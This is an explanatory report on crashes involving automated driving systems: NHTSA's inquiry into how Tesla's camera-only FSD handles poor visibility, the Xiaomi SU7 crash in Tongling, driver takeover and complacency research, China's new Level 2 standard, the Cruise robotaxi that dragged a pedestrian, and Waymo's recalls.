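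A camera-only system has to detect poor visibility from indirect signs. Parts of the image may be washed out, edges may blur, lane lines may fade closer to the car than usual, or a tracked vehicle may vanish without having left the lane. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, names two Tesla programs meant to do this, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. The agency asked how many of their training examples contained fog, glare or dust, and at what threshold they classify visibility as degraded. The questions suggest that both programs learned from labelled examples. If so, they could miss conditions that were rare in training.

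The threshold involves the same tradeoff as braking for a doubtful obstacle. A detector that reacts whenever the sun is low would interrupt drivers on many clear evenings, and they would learn to ignore it. NHTSA asked Tesla which updates since April 2023 had reduced needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those updates had increased missed detections.

A correct alert must also come early enough for the driver to stop. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 104 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If it comes two seconds before impact, the driver can brake for only the last half-second, and the car still hits the obstacle at about 57 mph. An alert one second before impact leaves that driver no time to brake.

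These figures also assume that the driver can see the obstacle. In Arizona, the sun was in the driver's eyes and shining towards the cameras. A human supervisor is most useful when the human and the software fail at different times, but glare can impair both at once. Some drivers may see better by lowering a visor or moving their head.

The system should therefore respond to poor visibility before any obstacle appears. Slowing down would help more than an alert alone, because it shortens the stopping distance even if the driver does nothing. If the detector is wrong, slowing down is also less dangerous than braking hard, although a car moving much slower than the surrounding traffic creates another risk.

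### Tesla's updates and public claims

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that its updated degradation detection system "may have affected" three of them if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three, and by its estimate the other six would probably have happened anyway. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

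According to the July letter, Tesla also changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. Tesla may have wanted to avoid annoying drivers with frequent alarms, but the changes made the alert easier to miss, especially for a driver looking away from the screen. NHTSA asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety.

Tesla's more ambitious claim is that what it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Tesla described this as a breakthrough in April 2025, according to the document closing NHTSA's preliminary evaluation. The name suggests that the driving software uses the sensor's raw measurements, before they are processed into a picture for people to view. That could preserve faint differences like the 2,000 photons in the example above. But it could not recover detail from a pixel that had reached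 its limit, so the claim about glare is hard to accept without test results. Fog poses a further problem because much of the light from a distant object never reaches the camera.

Outsiders cannot check those results. In July 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) to keep its presentation on photon counting secret, saying disclosure would help competitors. It had made a similar request for parts of its first reply to the agency. Tesla also said in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) that "nefarious actors" could use the information to smear the brand.

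Tesla has also changed its cameras, but reports differ on which cars have the new ones. According to MarketBeat, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in April 2026 that the company had changed the cameras some months earlier and that NHTSA's filings concerned older vehicles. Transport Topics reports that Tesla had changed the cameras on older vehicles. If only new cars have the new cameras, the change does not help most of the 3.2 million cars under investigation.

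Tesla has encouraged drivers to trust FSD in these conditions. The July letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing that it can operate in all conditions. Tesla also tells owners to supervise FSD at all times, but a driver who believed the public statements would have less reason to take over in fog.

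Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a group of early users in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that list better speed handling in bad weather, which could help if it means the car slows down when visibility falls. The notes also describe less strict monitoring of the driver's attention in the faster driving profiles, so the drivers who choose to travel fastest may be the least ready for a late alert.

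### The case for cameras alone and the case for more sensors

Musk argues that people drive using only their eyesight, so a car should be able to drive with only cameras. AP reports that he has called lidar a "fool's errand". Tesla also argues that sensors can conflict. If the radar detects an obstacle and the camera doesn't, the software has to decide which one to rely on. The Delray Beach crash gives this argument some support, because emergency braking there required the camera and radar to agree, and they never did.

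A hypothetical $200 sensor would also add about $640 million in costs across 3.2 million cars. Tesla can train its software on recordings from a very large fleet of cars with cameras, but it would start with far fewer examples from a newly added sensor.

The comparison with human eyesight is weakest in glare, which had already contributed to one collision in Arizona before the Tesla arrived. A system with vision no better than a person's will share some of that person's failures. Conflicting sensor readings are a real problem, but a program can weight them according to conditions, relying more on radar in fog and more on cameras in clear air.

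If radar still tracks a vehicle after the cameras have lost it, the disagreement is evidence that the cameras are impaired. A camera-only car has to infer this from the same images that may be unreliable. According to Electrek, Tesla's engineers warned before the company removed radar that cameras alone would be vulnerable in poor visibility.

The waves from a typical car radar are about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a fog droplet, and mostly pass through fog. Lidar uses light, which has to cross the fog twice, so when visibility is 200 metres, the reflection from an object 104 metres away is about 4% as strong as it would be in clear air. Lidar can cope better with glare because it can filter out most of the sun's light.

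The best additional sensor therefore depends on the crash. Radar could well have helped where FSD lost track of a moving vehicle in fog or dust. It would less clearly have helped in the crash that killed Story, because the obstacles were a stopped vehicle and people on foot, both of which are hard for car radar to detect. Lidar would probably have been more useful there, if the air was clear.

NHTSA has asked Tesla how far away each sensor that FSD used from 2020 to 2026 could detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how accurately each sensor measured relative speed. These measurements would make the comparison less speculative.

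NHTSA also asked about "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation, and requested the supporting tests and internal messages about it. The agency considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. Its contents are not public and can't be determined from the title. It might argue for restoring radar, or it might describe a few incidents or a proposal that Tesla had good reasons to reject.

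Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting and the individual crashes. The agency has not published a finding based on the reply. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way, and it had not led to a recall. NHTSA usually aims to finish an engineering analysis within 18 months, which would be by September 2027 in this case.

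## The Xiaomi SU7 crash in Tongling, 2025, and the seconds a driver has to take over

On the night of 29 March 2025, three university students died when their Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling in Anhui, China. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and barriers directed traffic into a lane on the opposite side. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's Level 2 system for highways. Unlike the Ford in San Antonio, the SU7 detected the obstacle and warned its driver, who took over about a second later. The car still hit the barrier at about 97 km/h (60 mph).

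### Xiaomi's account of the crash

Xiaomi, a phone maker that began selling cars in 2024, released data from the car three days after the crash. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces the timeline:

| Time | What happened, according to Xiaomi |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA came on, at 116 km/h (72 mph) |
| 22:28:17 | The car gave a mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | The car told the driver to hold the steering wheel |
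| 22:44:24 | The car warned of an obstacle ahead and began to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver took control, steered 22 degrees left and pressed the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | The driver steered 1 degree right, with the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hit the barrier |
| 22:44:28 | The emergency call system activated |

Xiaomi is the only source for the speeds, the warnings and the driver's actions, and the impact speed is the company's estimate. The car's owner, who was engaged to one of the victims, told a Chinese newspaper that he was sceptical of Xiaomi's statement, though he confirmed that the company had contacted him when it said it had.

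The journalist Shen writes that the Tongling authorities set up a special investigation team. But road accident reports in China are usually not public, according to *Locked doors trapped driver in fatal 2025 Xiaomi Corp crash*, a Hindustan Times article about a later SU7 crash.

The closest thing to an official finding is a recall. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Xiaomi would update 116,887 SU7s, nearly a third of those it had delivered. Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks* reports that the regulator found defects in how NOA recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme situations. This weakness in the model fits the crash well but does not establish what went wrong in Tongling.

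The recall covered only the Standard version, the one that crashed. Gizmochina (2025) reports that this version relied on cameras, while the more expensive Pro and Max versions had lidar. Lidar might have detected a concrete barrier sooner at night, but Xiaomi's timeline does not give the distance at which the cameras first detected it.

### The warning in metres

At 116 km/h a car covers 32.2 metres every second. Under hard braking, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs 32.2²/(2 × 7), or about 74 metres, to stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds 48 metres, for a total of about 122 metres.

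In Xiaomi's timeline, the impact came two to four seconds after the warning. The distances below assume that the car slowed steadily from 116 to 97 km/h over that time, at an average speed of 29.6 metres per second.

| Time from warning to impact | Distance to the barrier at the warning | Result of hard braking from the moment of the warning | Result of hard braking one second later |
|---|---|---|---|
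| 2 seconds | 59 metres | Impact at 52 km/h | Impact at 93 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 89 metres | Stops 15 metres short | Impact at 57 km/h |
| 4 seconds | 118 metres | Stops 44 metres short | Stops 12 metres short |

The driver did not have the 122 metres that an ordinary reaction requires in any of the three cases. The software had a better chance, because it could have braked hard when it gave the warning. Instead, the car lost only 19 km/h before impact, an average deceleration of 1.3 to 2.6 metres per second squared. Part of that deceleration came from the driver, who pressed the brake pedal less than halfway while steering.

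Xiaomi said after the crash that the SU7's automatic emergency braking responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, but not to obstacles such as traffic cones and water-filled barriers. Tesla's emergency braking had a similar limitation when a Model X hit the crash cushion in Mountain View.

### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from a warning or takeover request until the driver first brakes, steers or switches the system off. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning included a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover. They responded more slowly when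 holding a phone or another device.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) tested 26 people in a simulator without time pressure, for *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who were watching the road and 6.1 seconds for drivers who were reading. The slowest took almost 26 seconds. At the SU7's speed, these times translate into the following distances:

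| Takeover time | Distance before braking begins | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second (the driver in Tongling, according to Xiaomi) | 32 metres | 106 metres |
| 2.7 seconds (average of the 129 studies) | 87 metres | 161 metres |
| 4.6 seconds (median, watching the road) | 148 metres | 222 metres |
| 6.1 seconds (median, reading) | 197 metres | 271 metres |

The driver in Tongling therefore reacted faster than people do in most experiments, but the warning came too late for almost anyone to avoid the crash.

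These studies mostly simulate Level 3 systems. A Level 2 driver should already be watching the road, which ought to make the response faster, but the system may never give a warning. Participants in a simulator also know that researchers are testing them and that nobody can get hurt.

A driver who has grabbed the wheel may still not know what is happening. For *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter showed people short animations of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Participants needed about seven seconds to place the surrounding cars reasonably well, and longer to judge the cars' speeds.

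In simulator experiments by Johanna Wörle and colleagues (2020), people the system had just woken responded more slowly and drove worse afterwards than when they had been awake, even though they had a full minute's notice. The driver in Fairfield, who said he had slept while his Tesla drove into a police roadblock, would have had to wake, understand the scene and brake within seconds.

### Automation complacency

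The classic evidence for automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails, is a 1993 laboratory experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Volunteers did a simplified flying task on a computer while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. The problem largely disappeared when they only had to watch the gauges, which suggests that complacency depends on having something else to attend to. In a car, the distraction is often a phone, as it was for the operator in Tempe.

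Weeks of trouble-free driving have a similar effect on the road. For *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Ian Reagan and colleagues lent cars to volunteers and filmed them driving. After a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving without assistance. The trial was small and recorded behaviour, not crashes.

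A test-track experiment by Trent Victor and colleagues (2018), *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, is more troubling, because some drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. Seventy-six people drove for about half an hour in a car that seemed to steer and brake almost perfectly. The car then failed to avoid an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a stuffed garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit it, and many of them had expected the car to deal with it.

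Complacency can also be fatal when the obstacle is ordinary. In October 2025, a Changan Qiyuan A07 using driver assistance hit a broken-down semi-trailer on an expressway in Jiangxi, killing a family of three. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* reports that the car failed to detect the trailer and that the driver's hands had been off the wheel for about 13 seconds. The official investigation mainly blamed over-reliance and distraction. Like the NTSB's report on Tempe, it ranked the failures of the person supervising the software above those of the software.

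### How driver monitoring works and fails

The oldest common method of checking for hands on the wheel measures torque, the small twisting force a hand applies when holding it. The method is cheap, but a still hand may apply almost no torque. When researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, followed 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot, about half of the attention warnings came while the driver already had a hand on the wheel. Drivers who get many such warnings learn to nudge the wheel without looking up.

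The sensor can also register a hand when there is none. City News Service describes drivers fooling it by hanging a weight of a few hundred grams on one side of the wheel. In *脱手五秒就报警*, the motoring columnist 车德钢 (2026) recounts a Chinese case in which a drunk driver used a device to defeat the monitoring and slept in the passenger seat. A court convicted him of dangerous driving. A wheel that senses skin contact is harder to fool with a weight, but it cannot detect where the driver is looking.

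To check whether a driver is watching the road, carmakers use a camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software finds the face, estimates the direction of the head and eyes, and starts a timer when they turn away from the road. Sunglasses or strong sunlight can hide the eyes, and a driver may cover the camera. The software may also mistake a glance at a phone held just below the windshield for a glance at the road. Some people in Victor's experiment watched the obstacle until they hit it, so even a perfect gaze camera would not have flagged them.

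In March 2024 IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems. It checked whether each system monitored both the driver's gaze and hands, how quickly its warnings escalated, and what happened if the driver ignored them. Eleven, including Tesla's and Ford's, received the lowest grade, poor. Two were marginal, one from Lexus was acceptable, and none was good. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) now gives European testers a procedure for assessing driver engagement as part of a car's safety rating.

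### Whether supervision can work

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected that designers automate a task because people are unreliable, then ask those same people to watch the machine and step in when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and their skills fade without practice. Better software makes monitoring harder, since a driver who has to intervene once in 10,000 miles goes about 150 hours at highway speed between interventions.

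Defenders of driver assistance reply that unassisted drivers also text and fall asleep, and that a car with assistance has two chances to notice a hazard. Whether the second chance helps depends on how much less careful the driver becomes. Let h be the share of hazards that an unassisted driver misses, s the share that the system misses, and d the share of the system's misses that the assisted driver also misses. Assistance then reduces collisions if

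s × d < h

Suppose an unassisted driver misses one hazard in 1,000 and the system misses one in 20. The assisted driver can miss up to one in 50 of the hazards the system misses, 20 times the unassisted rate, before the combination becomes more dangerous than driving alone. If drivers missed 28% of the system's failures, as in Victor's staged test, the system could miss no more than about one hazard in 280 for the combination to be as safe as driving alone.

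The formula leaves out hazards that the system creates, such as steering towards the barrier at Mountain View. Good monitoring lowers d, so in principle it could make assisted driving safer than unassisted driving.

Some studies suggest that drivers can stay attentive. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues, found that drivers used Autopilot for about a third of their miles and generally responded well when it got into difficulty. Those drivers knew that cameras were recording them, and they may have been unusually interested in the technology. In the IIHS study of Autopilot users, drivers let far fewer warnings escalate after the first week, so warnings do change behaviour, though perhaps only by teaching drivers how to stop them.

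Crash data give less support to defenders of partial automation. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, examined records for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. An earlier IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino (2017), however, found that automatic emergency braking with a collision warning cut rear-end crashes by about half. Drivers can have that protection without handing over the steering. Partial automation supervised by a driver may yet prove safer than ordinary driving, but most of the benefit measured so far comes from automatic emergency braking.

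### China's rules on driver assistance

China had begun to tighten its rules before the Tongling crash. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission* describes a notice on recalls and remote updates that the industry ministry and the market regulator issued on 25 February 2025. According to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*, the new rules require carmakers to report the details of an update to the government before releasing it, and to get approval for major changes.

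On 16 April 2025, less than three weeks after the crash, the ministry met nearly 60 industry representatives. Officials banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" in advertisements for driver assistance, according to a Reuters report based on a transcript and carried by Insurance Journal. *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025) reports that the ministry's public statement, which was less specific, told companies to test their systems rigorously, explain the limits and avoid exaggeration. Carmakers soon renamed their products. According to 车德钢, Xiaomi replaced "smart driving" with "assisted driving" in its system's name, and Tesla removed the abbreviation FSD from its Chinese website.

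The larger change is GB 47955-2026, China's first mandatory standard for Level 2 systems. The ministry started work on it in 2024, and regulators approved it on 27 June 2026, according to 新京报's *《智能网联汽车 组合驾驶辅助系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. About 70% of new passenger cars in China now have Level 2 systems. Xiaomi, Tesla and many other carmakers helped draft the standard, according to Internet Info Agency's *Draft Mandatory National Standard for Level 2 ADAS Released* (2026).

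华龙网's *智驾“强标”日前发布，明年1月实施* (2026) lists the main requirements of the mandatory standard for assisted driving. Above 10 km/h, the car must monitor the driver's hands and gaze, and warn the driver after five seconds without either hands on the wheel or eyes on the road. If the driver covers the camera, the car disables automatic lane changes. Repeated violations lock the driver out of the system for at least half an hour. New models must also pass 46 track tests and at least 72 hours of road tests, and carry a tamper-resistant data recorder.

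车德钢 gives the full sequence of warnings for a driver who looks away. The first comes after five seconds, a stronger one three seconds later, and a demand to take control immediately five seconds after that. If the driver doesn't respond within another ten seconds, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The sequence takes 23 seconds, or about 740 metres at the SU7's speed, before the car must start its emergency response. The car would travel 161 metres in the first five seconds alone, and in Tongling less than five seconds passed between the warning and the impact. A stricter limit would catch more inattention but would also interrupt drivers who were checking a mirror or a junction sign.

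The standard therefore also sets a minimum for the software. At 80 km/h, the system must recognise a stationary obstacle 120 metres ahead and stop smoothly, which takes a deceleration of about 2.1 metres per second squared. If the SU7 had detected the barrier at 120 metres while travelling at 116 km/h, it would have needed about 4.3 metres per second squared, well within what its brakes could do. But a system that passes at 80 km/h may do worse at 116 km/h, at night, with a type of barrier that was rare in its training data.

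Courts may also get better evidence than Xiaomi's timeline. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance in September 2026 that lets judges order manufacturers to hand over true and complete driver-assistance data when needed to establish the cause of a crash.

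## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and threw her into the next lane. A driverless robotaxi in that lane ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

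The robotaxi was an empty Level 4 car belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The Xiaomi in Tongling had at least warned a driver, but the Cruise car had nobody on board to take over or to look underneath before it moved.

Most of the detail comes from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and filed with California regulators. The law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote the report, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote its technical annex. The public copy omits much of Exponent's analysis as confidential. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

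| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Robotaxi's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 mph | The woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | 13.5 mph | She left the robotaxi's lane and entered the Nissan's |
| −4.7 | 15 mph | She stopped because oncoming traffic blocked her way |
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, when the robotaxi was 21.5 feet from the point where it hit her |
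| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software sent steering and braking commands |
| 0 | 18.6 mph | The robotaxi hit her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stopped |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 mph | It began to pull over |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stopped for good |

### How the software lost track of her

The software had detected the woman 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her and correctly labelled her as a pedestrian. While she crossed its lane, the robotaxi more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The prediction was right, but the extra speed left less time to react to anything unexpected. Koopman thinks speeding up may have broken California's crosswalk law, which requires drivers to slow down or take any other action necessary to protect the pedestrian.

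About two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But the planner checked only whether either of them would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

After the Nissan hit her, the woman was on its hood and then its roof for 1.7 seconds, and Cruise's software began to track her only intermittently, perhaps because a person tumbling over a car looks and moves so differently from one who is walking. The software last labelled her correctly 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. Uber's program in Tempe had a different fault, which was that it discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions whenever it changed her label.

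The advantage of detecting occupied space is that a car can brake for an object it hasn't identified. The robotaxi did this, but the detection came too late to prevent the impact.

### Whether the first impact was avoidable

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman if the software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, so the software would have had to react instantly. Exponent's figures imply that the brakes took about 0.2 seconds to act and then slowed the car by about 7 metres per second squared. If the software had needed another 0.2 seconds to react, the robotaxi would have hit her at about 11 mph instead of 18.6 mph.

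The robotaxi could have started braking earlier, though. The Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that last moment, in view of the robotaxi's cameras. Exponent nevertheless says the robotaxi might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to that collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own stopping calculation.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. Drivers typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking to a stop from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. That adds up to at least 3.1 seconds, but the robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

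But a car takes longer to reach a given point when it is braking, so distance is a better test than time. When the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the place where it later hit her. A driver who took 2 seconds to react would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and 4 more while braking, stopping about 3 metres short of her. A driver who took more than about 2.4 seconds would have hit her, and one who took 3 seconds would have done so before starting to brake.

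A fairly quick driver who saw the first collision could therefore have avoided the second. Exponent points out that glare or the windshield pillar might have hidden the first collision from some drivers. A driver who reacted only when the pedestrian landed in the lane could not have stopped in time.

### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the Cruise car's programmed response depended partly on where it had been hit. If the front of the car hit a person, the car would make an emergency stop and stay where it was. The software treated a side impact as less severe and would have the car pull over to the outermost lane.

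The software located an impact by checking where it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. How it had classified her made no difference at this stage, because it treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person.

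The second error was in the robotaxi's stored map, which mislabelled the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane and had no need to pull over, but the software kept searching for a place to stop. If the software had identified the impact location correctly, or if the map had been right, the car would probably have stayed still.

The woman's body held the car back as it moved, and a front wheel spun. The left rear wheel was also turning at a different rate from the others. Four seconds after the car set off, the software treated this mismatch as a malfunction and began to stop the car, which took another three seconds. The car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Her feet and lower legs were in a side camera's view throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but never identified or tracked them.

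Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault, but Cruise's design did not account for a person underneath the car. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

### When pulling over is the wrong response

The robotaxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Driverless cars need a fallback like this, and there are good reasons to leave the traffic lane. A stationary car can be deadly, as the two Teslas that stopped on freeways in Florida and Arizona in October 2025 show. Cruise had also faced criticism in San Francisco for cars that stopped and blocked traffic, including emergency vehicles.

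Pulling over is safe only if the space around and beneath the car is clear. The software is least likely to detect this correctly in a collision, because the object may be too close for the sensors or may have moved in a way the software did not predict.

The braking formula from earlier also applies to this choice. Let M be the harm of moving with a person underneath, N the harm of briefly blocking the lane, and p the probability that somebody is there. The car should stay still if p is greater than N / (N + M). If moving would be 1,000 times as harmful as waiting, the car should wait whenever p is above about 0.1%. After a car has hit something that might be a person, p is surely higher than that. The decision is harder on a highway at night, where N is much larger.

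Koopman recommends that a car wait for remote staff before it moves after a collision. Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona connected to the robotaxi within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote worker recalled seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Quinn Emanuel could not interview the remote workers to verify this.

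Remote staff can also make mistakes. They reported the crash as a "minor collision", and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called emergency services; a bystander called them. A safer rule would therefore keep the car still until somebody has confirmed that nobody is underneath, even if the remote worker sees nothing wrong.

### What Cruise told regulators

At 3:45 the next morning, Cruise's director of systems integrity told colleagues in an internal chat that the car had moved with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials that day. But senior staff were preoccupied with news reports that blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan. Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian", and showed them a video that ended at the impact.

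Cruise planned to show regulators a 45-second video that included the dragging and let it "speak for itself". In the meeting with NHTSA, the video kept freezing, and the presenter paused it at the impact and apparently never restarted it. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video less than three hours later. About an hour after that, it filed the written report that NHTSA's Standing General Order requires. The report is supposed to describe what happened after the crash, but neither it nor the update a week later mentioned the dragging.

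Accounts differ on how much of the video the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) saw. The DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) says that the video shown to the department ended at the first stop, and that the department learned of the second movement from another agency. All but one of the Cruise employees at the meeting said they had played the full video, though with connection problems. A search of the presenter's computer did not settle the matter. Whether or not the full video played, Cruise did not mention the dragging. City transport, police and fire officials saw the full video without interruption that afternoon, noticed the car moving again and asked about it.

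Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had intended to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. Cruise gave regulators the full video, which partly supports that finding, since a company determined to hide the dragging is unlikely to have sent it. But a Cruise lawyer had called the car's movement the "biggest issue" before the NHTSA meeting, and two employees heard second-hand that a colleague was relieved the DMV had not asked about it.

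Quinn Emanuel interviewed no regulators for its report. *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* (Smith, 2024) also points out that the firm's clients included Cruise and GM, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

Cruise's later settlement with federal prosecutors considerably weakens the report's conclusion. Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction if it meets certain conditions.

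### The recall, the penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for commercial service and driverless testing. It said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless service everywhere two days later.

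Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies of its driverless system. Cruise said its software update would have kept the car still after the crash. The update changed how the software detected and responded to collisions, so it did not address the failure to anticipate that the Nissan might throw the woman into the robotaxi's path.

Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles. The chance of at least one such crash in five million miles would be about 39% if the true rate were one per 10 million miles, and about 5% if it were one per 100 million. The crash therefore fits the pessimistic end of Cruise's range better, although a single event is weak evidence.

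Cruise paid the injured woman $8 million, according to SFist (2024). The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined it $112,500 for withholding information for 15 days. Claims Journal (2024) reports that this was the maximum penalty, and that Cruise also agreed to report its California collisions to the commission. A consent order with NHTSA added a $1.5 million civil penalty. With the $500,000 from the criminal case, the penalties totaled about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the settlement with the victim.

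The damage to the business was much greater. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work and moved its engineers to work on driver assistance. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding the service, so the crash was probably not the only reason.

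Since July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, has required driverless cars to carry a two-way voice link that makes it easier for rescuers to reach the remote staff who oversee them. Emergency crews used this kind of link in the Cruise crash to ask that the car stay still, but that was about eight minutes after the impact, long after the dragging had ended.

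## Waymo's recalls for poles, closed lanes, school buses and hand signals

Waymo, once Cruise's main rival in San Francisco, now runs 4,488 driverless cars in the United States, all with cameras, lidar and radar. The company has recalled its driving system at least eight times since 2024. In most cases the sensors apparently picked up the object or situation, but the software misjudged it.

| Recall | Cars | What went wrong | Remedy |
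|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two cars hit a towed pickup after predicting the wrong path for it | New software |
| June 2024 | 672 | A car hit a utility pole that the software had given a low "damage score" | New software and maps |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates and chains | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on too early | New software |
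| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive, until a final remedy is ready |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | New software and better information about planned closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, until a final remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | A car stopped for a police officer, lost sight of the officer and drove on | New software |

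The numbers rise mainly because the fleet has grown. Waymo owns all the cars and updates them remotely, so it has often finished the repair before it files the recall.

### A towed pickup and a utility pole

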